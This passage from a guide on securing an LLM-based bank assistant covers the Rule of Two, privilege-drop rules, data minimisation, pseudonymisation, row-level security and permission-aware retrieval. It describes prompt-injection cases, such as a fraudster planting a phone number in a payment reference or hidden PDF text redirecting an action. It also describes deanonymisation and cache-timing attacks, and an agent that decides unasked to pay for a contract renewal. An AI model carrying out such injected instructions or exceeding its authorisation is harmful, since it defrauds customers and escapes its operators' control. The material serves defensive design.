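Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover harmful changes. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

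- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (such as by editing a record) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must validate what the agent does. The name comes from a Chromium browser project rule that developers should not combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same code.

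Meta's example is an agent that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Its developers could keep out untrusted input by letting the agent read only emails from trusted senders, though an attacker might take over a trusted sender's account. They could remove its access to private data by running it in a test environment, but it would then be useless for a real inbox. Or they could restrict what it sends, by letting it write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that such checks shift the burden to users, who often fail at them.

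An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. An injection from a web page might still be in the context, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

The main dispute is about agents that process untrusted input (A) and can change things (C) but have no access to private data or sensitive systems (B). Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that combining A and C can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

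The reply closes the gap, but it makes the rule depend on what counts as a sensitive system. At the bank, a tool that edits customers' addresses has to count as both B and C, so an assistant that has this tool cannot read anything a stranger has written unless someone checks its actions. A team that thought of B only as private data could miss this.

Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an agent's answers. Misinformation could be serious for the bank. A fraudster might use a payment reference to make the assistant tell a customer that her account is under attack and that she should ring a number, which is the fraudster's own. The customer could lose her savings even though the assistant has changed nothing and contacted nobody outside the chat.

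The rule can be too strict because it treats each input as either trustworthy or untrustworthy. A logged-in customer might try to jailbreak the assistant, so the bank has reason to treat her messages as untrustworthy. An assistant that lets her change her own address then has all three properties and needs supervision. Yet a bank's website can let customers change their addresses without staff approval, because each customer can access only their own record. Meta's rule does not take such limits on access into account. Meta also accepts that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background processes in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

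### Privileges that drop to the author's

David C quotes a rule that can make that distinction. Under it, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The customer may change her own address, so a model that has read only her words may change it for her. David C applies the rule to email, arguing that nobody would give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so a model that reads outsiders' emails should not have access either.

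Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give the rule a formal version. Let P(u, a) mean that person u has permission for action a, and let X be the set of everyone whose text has influenced the model. The model may then take only the actions in

Permitted(X) = { a : P(u, a) for every u in X }

Adding a person to X can remove actions from this set but never add any. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action can then go ahead if anyone who influenced it lacked permission for it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every action passes through the check and that the system has a complete record of who wrote what.

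Ordinary software has to record who wrote each piece of text, because a model cannot reliably work that out from the text itself. "Send my new card to 14 Mill Lane" reads the same whether the customer or a thief wrote it. A defence that receives only the text, and always gives the same answer to the same input, must either allow both requests or refuse both.

This form of the rule is very strict. When the assistant reads someone's payment reference, that person joins X, which blocks further lookups, as in the garage example. A stranger could therefore disable the assistant for any customer by sending her a penny.

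The order in which an agent reads and acts therefore matters. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest that an agent should take sensitive actions before it reads untrusted text, or read that text in an isolated process. An earlier answer to this problem in computer security is Biba's low-water-mark rule, under which a program that reads less trusted information becomes less trusted itself. The LOMAC system applied that rule to ordinary computers, where security and usefulness conflicted in the same way.

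A less drastic option is to limit which parts of an action a text may influence. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs into spreadsheets and file a report in a named code repository. The PDFs may supply the contents of the spreadsheets and the report, but only the user may supply the repository's name. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, software blocks the action. Similarly, an email to the bank could supply the description of a complaint but never the account number.

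Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and their software allowed no unsafe action. When they treated all sources as equally trusted, it allowed 94% of the events it should have blocked. The results are preliminary because the researchers have not yet tested the software against adaptive attacks.

The privilege-drop rule is too lax in other ways. An attacker can still use any rights they already have, so someone who steals a customer's session gets all of that customer's rights. Copying text can also hide who wrote it. If a call-centre worker pastes a stranger's email into a case note, the system may record the worker as the author. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt assume this does not happen, but a bank would have to prevent it. Their guarantee also covers only the kind of action, so permission to refund a fee does not limit the amount. It does not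 cover messages at all.

Text can also influence a decision without containing an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. For example, a customer who invents a story of hardship to get a refund gives the model false evidence, and the model has to read that evidence to make the decision. The privilege-drop rule prevents this only if the bank treats granting a refund as an action customers aren't permitted to take.

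### The rules applied to the bank's four tasks

The table gives each task its own session and its own tools, and treats the logged-in customer as trusted.

| Task | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege-drop rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer balance questions | Passes if the chat cannot load images or show outside links | Passes on the same condition | Fails if the model looks anything up after reading a payment reference | Restrict |
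| Change a postal address | Passes, with no outsider's text | Passes, with no outsider's text | Passes, because customers may change their own address | Use a form |
| Refund fees | Passes, with no outsider's text | Passes, with no outsider's text | Fails, because customers may request refunds but not grant them | Restrict |
| Read customer emails | Fails | Fails without supervision | Fails, because a stranger may not see any records | Split |
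| All four in one session | Fails | Fails without supervision | Fails | Refuse |

For balance questions, ordinary software can fetch the logged-in customer's balance and recent transactions and pass them to the model. The model needs no lookup tool, so an injection in a payment reference cannot make it look up another account. The software can also leave out payment references unless the customer asks about them, which makes it harder for a fraudster to plant a false phone number. The chat should show only plain text.

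Changing an address passes all three rules despite having one of the worst outcomes in the inventory. The rules deal with who wrote the text, so they don't cover a model entering the wrong address or a thief using a stolen session. The task also passes only if its session is kept separate. If the customer asks about the garage and then says she has moved house, the payment references are still in the context when the model edits her record.

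When a customer asks for a refund, the model can read the complaint and identify which fee it concerns. Fixed software then checks the fee against the bank's refund policy and, if the policy allows a refund, returns the money to the account that paid the fee. A member of staff handles any case the policy does not cover, so a customer cannot get a refund just by persuading the model with a moving story.

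The email task fails every rule and has to be split. One model could read each email without access to any customer records, and a separate system could handle the request. But RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, points out that if a model summarises an untrusted document for an agent that can edit a live system, the document's author can still influence that system. The bank's email model should therefore choose one label from a fixed list, such as "lost card" or "complaint". An attacker could then at most send an email to the wrong queue. The bank can reply with a standard message that asks the customer to log in, but it can no longer answer account questions by email.

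### When to use a form, a search page or fixed software

A form is the better choice when the bank knows what information it needs. An address has a few standard fields, and using a model to extract them from a conversation adds a chance of error. With a form, the customer can check each field before submitting the form. A search page is enough when the answer is in a published document, such as the list of fees. Fixed software suits decisions that staff can write down as rules, such as refunding a customer's first late-payment fee in a year.

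Fixed software also tends to stop when it meets a case nobody planned for. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice system that finds a subscription about to lapse. Conventional software stops because renewing it is outside its rules. An agent may decide that renewal would help it finish the task and try to pay, which could commit the company to a new contract. The payment might be within every spending limit even though nobody had authorised the contract.

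These alternatives have drawbacks. A customer has to know that she needs the address form and where to find it, while an assistant lets her describe the problem in her own words. Search pages return documents, so she has to work out how the policy applies to her. Fixed software passes unusual cases to staff, which takes longer and costs money, and someone has to update its rules whenever the policy changes. OpenAI also warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can lead people to use less well-governed tools. An employee who finds the bank's approved system too limited might paste customers' emails into a public chatbot.

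The bank can keep some of the convenience by letting the model choose a form without filling it in. When a customer says she has moved house, the model selects "change of address" from a fixed list, and the website shows a button that opens the form. If an injection makes the model choose the wrong form, the customer sees a form she didn't ask for and can close it.

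## Removing personal data before it reaches the model

The bank now has a short list of tasks for the assistant, and most of them still require some information about the customer. Anything the bank's software puts in the context could appear in an answer or stay on a supplier's server, so the software should first remove anything the task doesn't require. This is data minimisation, which means collecting and passing on only the personal data needed for a stated purpose.

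### Five methods on one message

Suppose a customer logs in and types:

> This is Priya Nair, account 40718822. Hollis Garage charged me £180 twice on Friday. Can I have an overdraft until I get it back? Ring me on 07700 900123 and not my husband Dev, who is head teacher at Mill Lane Primary.

The table shows what each method does to this message, or to the records that the software would send with it.

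| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Don't fetch the field | Name, address, date of birth, a year of transactions | Date of birth, last week's card payments |
| Send a derived fact | Born 9 March 1984 | Over 18: yes |
| Replace identifiers with stand-ins | "This is Priya Nair, account 40718822." | "This is CUSTOMER-1, account ACCOUNT-1." |
| Detect and redact | "Ring me on 07700 900123 and not my husband Dev, who is head teacher at Mill Lane Primary." | "Ring me on REMOVED and not my husband REMOVED, who is head teacher at REMOVED." |
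| Use a local model | The supplier's server receives the whole message | The bank's own server receives the whole message |

Not fetching a field is the strongest method, because there is then no personal data to detect or mask. When an answer does not depend on the customer's address, for example, the database query leaves the address out, so no mistake by the model can reveal it.

The next best option is to give the model a fact derived from the data. The bank lends only to adults, so ordinary software can check a customer's date of birth and tell the model only whether the customer is an adult. The date itself can help identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of the US population.

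Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with stand-ins that can be traced back only with separately held information. Here that information is a table linking CUSTOMER-1 to Priya Nair, and the bank's software uses it to put her name back into the answer. The bank already knows her name and account number, so the software can search the message for exact matches, though it will miss her name if she misspells it.

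Her message also contains details that the bank has no record of, such as where her husband works. To redact those, a detector has to judge which words identify someone, and it will sometimes be wrong.

A local model runs on the bank's own servers, which protects against leaks at the supplier. But any personal data stays in the message, and the model could still show the message to the wrong customer.

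### The legal basis

Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The UK's version has the same wording. The UK regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to identify the minimum data they need, hold no more than that, and be able to show that they have a process for doing so. The word "adequate" also sets a lower limit. A bank that removed so much data that its assistant gave wrong answers about overdrafts could breach the same clause.

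Which data is necessary depends on the purpose, and companies tend to define purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests tying the purpose to the task the user has given an agent. The difficulty is working out which data the agent needs to carry out a request made in ordinary language.

Pseudonymised data normally remains personal data for anyone who can reverse it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, confirmed this in guidelines it adopted in January 2025, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). The bank has the table that links CUSTOMER-1 to Priya Nair, so its duties to her still apply to the pseudonymised message.

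It is less clear whether the message is also personal data for the model's supplier. The EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, sent people's comments to the consultancy Deloitte but kept the key linking them to names. The EU's data protection supervisor argued that the comments were still personal data because the Board could link them back to people. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice took what the legal news site Mondaq calls a "relative approach", in which the answer depends on whether the party in question can reasonably identify the people concerned.

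Regulators are still working out how to apply the judgment. Inside Privacy reports that the EDPB consulted 115 participants on this in December 2025, as part of its work on the pseudonymisation guidelines. In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation, the first at EU level since 2014, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Both sets of guidelines cover personal data in general, so they apply to text sent to a language model. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models deals mainly with the models themselves, including when a trained model counts as anonymous.

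### Choosing data by task

Research on giving an agent only the data its task needs goes back to *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a personal assistant that knows a user's details and talks to outsiders, such as a restaurant taking a booking. An outsider may try to get more of these details than the booking requires. In one of the paper's attacks, the outsider claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the assistant revealed the user's age.

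In the ordinary design, one model receives the user's whole profile and selects what to share. Bagdasarian and colleagues split the job between two models. The first selects the profile fields relevant to the task before any outsider has sent a message. The second exchanges messages with the outsider and receives only those fields. It has to request any other field from the user.

The researchers tested both designs on invented profiles. An ordinary agent running on Google's Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the details it should have withheld when there was no attack. Under attack, it withheld only 45%, while the split design withheld 97%. But without an attack, the split design shared 89% of the details the outsider legitimately needed, compared with 99% for the ordinary agent, so a restaurant might not get a phone number for a booking.

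These models are long out of date, and Gemini Ultra also decided which details were appropriate to share, which probably inflates its scores. But the second model cannot reveal a field it never received, even if an attacker persuades it to try, so the protection depends on how well the first model interprets the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues described only the general area, such as health, instead of the specific task, the share of private details withheld fell from 97% to 69% even without an attack.

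They rejected fixed lists of permitted fields because a personal assistant has too many tasks and kinds of data for anyone to list. The bank's assistant has only a few of each, so staff can write a list for each task. Such a list is a control outside the model, so it avoids the risk that a model will choose the wrong fields.

Minimisation also applies to data the model sends out. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) tested three models from 2024, and 81–88% of the models' tool calls included sensitive data the tool did not need. Explicit privacy instructions reduced this to 36–76%. They then wrote software that trims each call to what the tool requires. On 307 calls, it cut their measure of privacy exposure by 81–92%, and every call still contained what its task needed. The bank would want something similar if its assistant used an outside service to look up the garage.

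### The effect on answers

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much personal detail a prompt can lose before the answer gets worse. For each of 533 prompts, their software began with a heavily stripped version and restored details step by step until the answer was good enough. Answers to exam questions had to be correct, while for real users' chat prompts, another model judged whether the answer was as good as the answer to the full prompt.

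GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details in the chat prompts. It needed only a vaguer version of another 8.6%, such as "a city in the U.S." instead of "New York". The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could do without only 19.3%.

These are best cases, because the software could try many versions and compare the results. When models had to choose in one pass what to remove, they usually kept too much, often making details vaguer when they could have deleted them. The bank could run the slow search in advance on invented messages to learn which fields affect the answers, then write its lists accordingly.

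*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that anonymising the input hurt the more capable models most. This is probably compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result, despite the apparent contradiction. Their search put back any detail that mattered, whereas anonymising everything removes those details too, and a model that made good use of them loses more.

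The same study found by far the largest losses on a benchmark that requires a model to find answers in supplied documents. The garage question is this kind of task. If the software removes "Hollis Garage" from the customer's message, the model cannot match her question to a payment. Replacing the name with MERCHANT-1 in both the message and the transaction list lets the model make the match. This may be why reversible methods such as pseudonymisation did clearly better than redaction in the study.

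Other tests differ on how much redaction reduces usefulness. *Redakto* (2026), which presents a redaction tool, reports that in most cases the redacted text was not much less useful. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, used a model to compare answers to original and redacted prompts, and it chose the answer to the original in 78% of 50 cases. However, a small model both wrote and judged the answers, and its choices do not show how much worse the other answers were. The bank would have to run its own comparison, because the effect depends on whether answering its customers' questions requires the details it removes.

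### Putting the real values back

Stand-ins add a step that can go wrong, because the software has to recognise them in the model's answer. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested this step on invented contracts, letters, personnel files and medical summaries in UK English and Russian. Two models summarised and replied to the version of each document with stand-ins, and the software then restored the original values.

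In 760 English answers, the software failed to restore a stand-in only once. It did worse in Russian, restoring about 95% of names, mainly because Russian surnames change endings depending on their grammatical role and the software often chose the wrong one. Beskorovainyi wrote both the software and the test, which checked only that each value appeared somewhere in the answer, not that it was in the right place. The test would therefore pass an answer that swapped the payer and the payee, an error that matters to a bank.

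The models also invented stand-ins, such as one for a second organisation when the document named only one. These have no real value to restore, so the customer would see a meaningless code. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes software that restores a stand-in only if it matches an entry in the table and passes a further check, and leaves anything else as it is. This is a fail-safe default, because a code may puzzle the customer but showing her somebody else's name would be worse.

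Some systems use realistic stand-ins, such as another plausible name in place of Priya Nair. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) restored 99.9% of such values, although it protected only 67% of loosely written dates, times and ages. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports no leaks and no failed restorations in 1,124 queries, all from its own test set. Errors are harder to notice with realistic stand-ins. A customer who sees CUSTOMER-1 knows something has gone wrong, but she could mistake a plausible account number that the software failed to swap back for a real one.

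The bank also has to decide how long a stand-in should last. Agyemang and colleagues' software discards its table after each request, so the model cannot connect today's message with last week's complaint. If the customer is always CUSTOMER-1, the model can make that connection, but so can anyone who reads the supplier's logs. As her messages accumulate there, one of them is more likely to reveal who she is.

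### Identifiers that detectors miss

A detector can find nearly all identifiers and still leave something in most records, for the same reason that repeated attacks add up. If it finds each identifier with probability r and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of n is

P = 1 − rⁿ

With r at 98% and n at 50, P is about 64%. To bring P down to 1%, the detector would have to find 99.98% of identifiers.

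Beskorovainyi tested tools on 1,000 UK documents, each containing about 26 names, addresses, organisations, card numbers and similar values. The best existing tool, GLiNER Guard, found 95% of the structured identifiers, such as card and National Insurance numbers, and 89% of the rest. It left at least part of a value visible in 83.5% of documents, compared with the roughly 88% expected if its misses were independent. In 58% of documents, it left an entire value visible. That figure was 38% for clean documents and 86% for those with typing errors and odd number formats, which customers' messages are more likely to resemble.

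Beskorovainyi's combination of GLiNER Guard and extra rules left an entire value visible in only 0.2% of the UK documents. However, those documents came from the same generator he used to develop the rules, and he did not test the system on real documents.

Detectors differ in which personal data they miss. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a language model missed 22% of people's names in unfamiliar text, while Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, found every US social security number. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that current detectors found between 31% and 72% of personal details in legal and medical text. *REDACT* (2026) reports that Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

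The bank could therefore use fixed patterns to find numbers and a language model to find other personal data. It would have to run that model itself, since sending a message to a supplier for redaction discloses the message.

Adding patterns for the organisation's own identifiers is an easy improvement. When Agyemang and colleagues tested this, about 80% of employee numbers got through before they added a rule for the format, and none did afterwards. The bank can do the same for its account and customer numbers.

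### Identifying people without their names

Even a perfect detector of names and numbers would leave other clues to a person's identity. Lermen and colleagues collected posts by 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, usernames and links from summaries of the posts, then gave the summaries to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers note that people who publish their identity are easier to find than most.

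In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested defences against this kind of attack. They invented 822 interviews based on public facts about real people, so they could check each identification. The best models identified about 48% of the people. Wen and Li then applied various defences to 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve attacking set-ups had succeeded.

| Defence | Average success rate of the attackers |
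|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the text | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a model trained on past attacks marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace personal details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instruct the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

At least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews after masking, the usual method. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time. False details protected people better, but a bank that has to answer questions about real accounts could not use them.

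The instruction had the lowest success rate, but a real attacker would leave it out. The average also makes the instruction look more effective than it was, because in 37% of the cases where the model withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

Turning off web search did not remove the risk either. Three open-weight models still identified 15–28% of all the people in the study from what they had learned in training. This is relevant to the legal question of whether a supplier can reasonably identify someone from pseudonymised text. However, everyone in the study had a public profile, which most bank customers do not.

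When Zhou and colleagues asked models to recover redacted details, the models succeeded less than 8% of the time. This result looks more reassuring, but the models had only the message, with no web search, and had to recover particular missing words. An attacker who wants to know who wrote a message needs only enough clues to find one matching person.

*RAT-Bench* (2026) scores anonymisation tools by how well an attacking model can identify a person from the anonymised text. If the attacker recovers a direct identifier, such as a phone number, the tool has failed completely for that text. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the attacker's correct guesses narrow down who the person could be.

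In the bank's example, a detector might remove "Dev" but leave "head teacher at Mill Lane Primary". Anyone could then look up his name and infer that the customer is his wife. This error is realistic because the detector in Agyemang and colleagues' test missed 26% of organisation names.

Sometimes the details that identify a person are also the ones the model needs to give a useful answer. Agyemang and colleagues tried redaction on 20 passages that described people only by their roles and relationships, such as an executive whose wife works for a competitor. A judging model decided that 95% of the redacted passages still identified the person, and that all of them did after a model had also rephrased them. The sample was small and so was the judging model, but the result has a plausible explanation. If a passage is about a relationship, removing the relationship leaves nothing to answer.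 Priya Nair's overdraft question does not depend on her husband's job, so the bank can delete that detail without affecting the answer. But a customer who writes about a divorce or a death in the family may need an answer that depends on those circumstances.

### Hosting the model locally

The bank can send such messages to a local model instead. Agyemang and colleagues used a small local model to sort requests into simple and complex and to answer the simple ones. This kept 94% of the prompts with many personal details from reaching the supplier, but only 38% of those containing program code. After they redacted and rephrased the remaining prompts, none of the labelled personal details in 500 prompts reached the supplier word for word.

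That result has two weaknesses. The study did not measure the quality of the local model's answers, and it sorted requests by difficulty, so a sensitive request that looked complex would still go to the supplier. The bank could instead use a fixed rule based on where the text comes from, such as sending all customer emails to the local model, because customers may write anything in them. Open-weight models did badly in Google DeepMind's injection tests, but that matters less for a model that only chooses a label.

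If the local model is too weak for a task, a supplier may offer a trusted execution environment, in which hardware prevents the supplier's staff from reading the data during processing. Before sending any data, the bank's software can check a signed statement of what code is running there. Flaws in the hardware could still expose the data. In principle, a supplier could also run a model on encrypted data without decrypting it, but Agyemang and colleagues put the slowdown at 10,000 to 100,000 times.

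Data can leak between people who share a server, even with local hosting or special hardware. To save work, many servers store the computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes an attacker who guesses how someone else's prompt begins, sends that guess to the server and times how long the first word of the response takes to arrive. A fast response suggests that a recent prompt began with the same text, so the attacker can extend the guess and try again. How well this works depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the server is.

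If the bank's prompts put each customer's own records directly after the standard instructions, two customers' prompts will differ from that point on, so one customer's guesses about another's message will never match. This does not stop an employee who can send any prompt to the shared server.

*Mirage* (2026) explains that giving each user a separate store would close this leak but stop the server from reusing work between users. It proposes keeping the shared store and disguising response times when someone appears to be probing the store. A simpler compromise is for the bank to share only the computations for its standard instructions, which contain no personal data.

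Local hosting also does nothing about document searches that ignore permissions, or about staff reading the bank's own logs.

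## Keeping confidential records in systems that check permissions

The bank can only strip out data that the answer doesn't need, and the assistant needs a customer's balance to tell her what it is. The bank already keeps balances in a database that can check who may see each record, so the safest arrangement is to leave the records there and let the model run narrow queries.

### A balance query, step by step

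Suppose Priya Nair logs in and asks: "What's my balance?"

1. The bank's web server looks up her session and finds the customer number linked to it. This step relies on the login having identified her correctly.
2. The model receives her question and a list of tools. One tool, `get_balance`, takes a single argument, which must be either "current" or "savings".
3. The model produces the tool call `get_balance("current")`. The call contains no customer number, because the tool has no place for one.
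4. Ordinary software adds the customer number from the session and sends a prewritten query to the database, using a database account that can read balances and nothing else.
5. The database applies its row-level rules, which limit the query to rows belonging to that customer.
6. One value comes back, £312.40, and the model puts it in a sentence.

A row-level rule is a condition that the database engine adds to every query on a table. In PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, the bank could switch on row-level security for its accounts table and write:

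`CREATE POLICY own_rows ON accounts USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);`

The bank's software sets `app.customer_id` from the session. A query for every account in the bank then returns only Priya's accounts. If the software does not set the ID, the query fails, which is a fail-safe default.

An injection in a payment reference could still make the model call `get_balance`, but the call would return Priya's own balance. The model also cannot enter the wrong customer number by mistake. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) applies the same approach to a commercial property-management system in which many client organisations share the same database tables. It removes the client's identifier from the agent's tools and leaves enforcement to the database. In tests of how the software handled access claims, three checks failed because the software returned an unexpected error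 code, but it refused the request each time.

Row-level rules can fail if they are set up carelessly. Software often reuses database connections to save time, so a customer number left over from one request could apply to the next customer's query. The bank has to set the number again for each request and clear it afterwards. PostgreSQL also exempts administrators and, by default, a table's owner from the rules, so the assistant must not connect as either.

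### Free-form SQL under a shared account

Many teams instead let the model write its own SQL so it can answer questions nobody planned for. The assistant often connects through a shared service account, a single database login it uses for every customer. For Priya, the model might write `SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE account_no = 40718822`.

Only the condition at the end of the query limits the result to her account, and the model wrote that condition. The model could leave it out or get a digit wrong, and a prompt injection could change it. Parameterised queries do not help here, because the model writes the command itself. The database receives a valid query from a login with permission to read everything, so it returns all matching records.

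A compromise is to let the model write SQL but keep the row-level rules, which still apply if the model's query leaves out a condition. However, with the policy above, a model that can write any SQL could also change `app.customer_id` to someone else's number. The bank would have to tie the rule to something the query cannot alter, such as a separate database login for each customer.

Even a correctly configured access rule can leak data when users can write rich queries. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) studied row-level security in PostgreSQL and the equivalent rules for documents in the search systems Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. These systems keep everyone's data in shared indexes and filter out what a user isn't allowed to see. An attacker can use range queries to repeatedly halve the range in which a hidden value must lie, until only one value remains.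 A balance between zero and £1 million has about 100 million possible values in pence, so 27 halvings are enough to find it.

That attack requires the attacker to choose the ranges, and `get_balance` does not accept ranges. The narrow tool therefore makes up for a weakness in the row-level rule, and the rule in turn limits the rows returned if a programmer writes a faulty query for the tool.

### Searching documents without losing their permissions

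The assistant also needs policies, letters and past complaints, which the bank keeps in a document store. Each file has an access control list showing who may open it. To make the files searchable by meaning, software splits each one into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words, computes an embedding for each chunk and saves both in an index. Unless the software also copies the file's access list to every chunk, the index contains text with no record of who may read it.

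A search then ranks chunks by how closely they match the question, regardless of whether the user has permission to read them. *Securing the Agent* (2026) found that searches without a permission check leaked other client organisations' data in 98–100% of probes.

Copied labels can go out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a policy change affects every chunk. If the bank reclassifies 10,000 files with 50 chunks each, the software has to update 500,000 labels, and searches use the old ones until it finishes. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) attributes both outdated results and leaks between clients to the common practice of using a specialised vector database as the only data layer, with permissions and other details in separate systems. Budigi and Sirigiri put everything in one PostgreSQL database, which can update a document and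 its permissions in a single step. In their tests on 50,000 documents, the documents and permissions always matched, and no client's data leaked to another.

The bank also has to decide whether to check permissions before or after the search. Suppose a branch employee may read 5% of the bank's documents, and the software retrieves the ten best matches and then removes those she may not read. If relevance and permission are unrelated, the expected number of readable results is

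10 × 0.05 = 0.5

and the chance that she gets none at all is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The software would have to retrieve 200 matches to leave ten readable ones on average, and 59 to have a 95% chance of leaving at least one.

In practice, relevance and permission are often related. An employee in the mortgage department mostly asks about mortgages and is allowed to read most of those files, so she will do better than this. If she asks about planned redundancies, the best matches will be confidential personnel files, and she will do worse.

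If the software checks permissions before ranking documents, all ten results will be ones the user may read. They may still be poor matches if the information she needs is in a file she cannot open, and the model might then base its answer on them. The software should therefore discard weak matches.

Checking first is also safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares these two methods with a third, which keeps separate indexes.

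| Method | Main weakness | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Check labels during the search | Complex rules are hard to express, and changes affect every chunk | Adequate if the labels are reliable |
| Keep a separate index for each group | Duplicate documents, and more indexes as groups multiply | Strong for the most sensitive documents |
| Remove forbidden results after the search | The index has already released the text, so one faulty filter exposes it | Insufficient alone |

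The book's example, an insurance claims system, uses all three. It checks labels during the search, filters the results afterwards, and keeps restricted documents in a separate index. The bank could do the same, with a separate index for fraud investigations.

None of these methods detects a malicious instruction in a document that the user is allowed to read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker with few privileges can plant one in a low-classification document. The permission check still limits which records a hijacked model can retrieve, but the model could misuse any other tools it has.

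Deleting a document may not remove it from the index either. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, describes a study in which deleted embeddings stayed in the index until someone rebuilt it. An attacker with access to the index could partly reconstruct the original text from those embeddings. In a test on clinical notes, the reconstruction barely worked even without protection, so the risk depends on the kind of text. The bank should still rebuild its index after deleting a customer's records.

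### Telling the model the access rules

Some designs give the model all the relevant records and the rules on who may see them. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) explain the appeal in *ACCESS DENIED INC*. One personnel document might contain both office addresses and performance reports. Software that can only block or allow the whole document must either withhold the harmless addresses or let employees read each other's reports. A model that understood the rules could share only the parts each employee is allowed to see.

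Their benchmark tests whether models do this. It uses an invented company with 45,233 employees and three sets of 3,500 questions, such as requests for a colleague's salary. For each question, the model receives the record of the person concerned, the records of five other employees, and two rules:

- Everyone may see all of their own data.
- A user may see someone else's data only if the user works in HR or is that person's supervisor.

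The model must reply with either the requested value or a fixed refusal. Some questions also include a false claim about who is asking, written in the style of the system prompt. The table shows how often each model gave the correct response.

| Model | Permitted requests | Forbidden requests | Requests with a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 95.5% | 65.5% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 57.6% | 44.5% |
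| GPT-4o mini | 57.3% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Phi-4 | 84.3% | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| R1-Qwen (32B) | 94.6% | 34.5% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 97.5% | 24.1% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 48.1% | 10.1% | 3.7% |

Grok-2 did best overall, but it still revealed the data in about a third of forbidden requests. Llama 3.3 had the highest score for permitted requests mainly because it answered almost everyone. GPT-4o mini's failures were mostly invented or badly formatted answers, not leaks. The rules also interfered with legitimate work, since GPT-4o gave supervisors the correct answer only 59% of the time.

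These models are now old, and newer ones follow access rules much better. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) asked models to write database queries for users whose roles let them see only certain rows, such as those for one department or region. The trial covered only 298 combinations of question and role.

| Model | Broke the access rules | Refused too much |
|---|---|---|
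| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 50.3% | 0.9% |

Today's best models may do better still, but a row-level rule can restrict a user to one department without depending on a model's judgement. Fazlija and colleagues accept that ordinary database controls could in theory manage structured data like theirs, and they want models that understand access rules to complement those controls, not replace them. When a document mixes confidential and other material, the bank can often avoid the problem by labelling each section separately or moving the confidential sections to another file.

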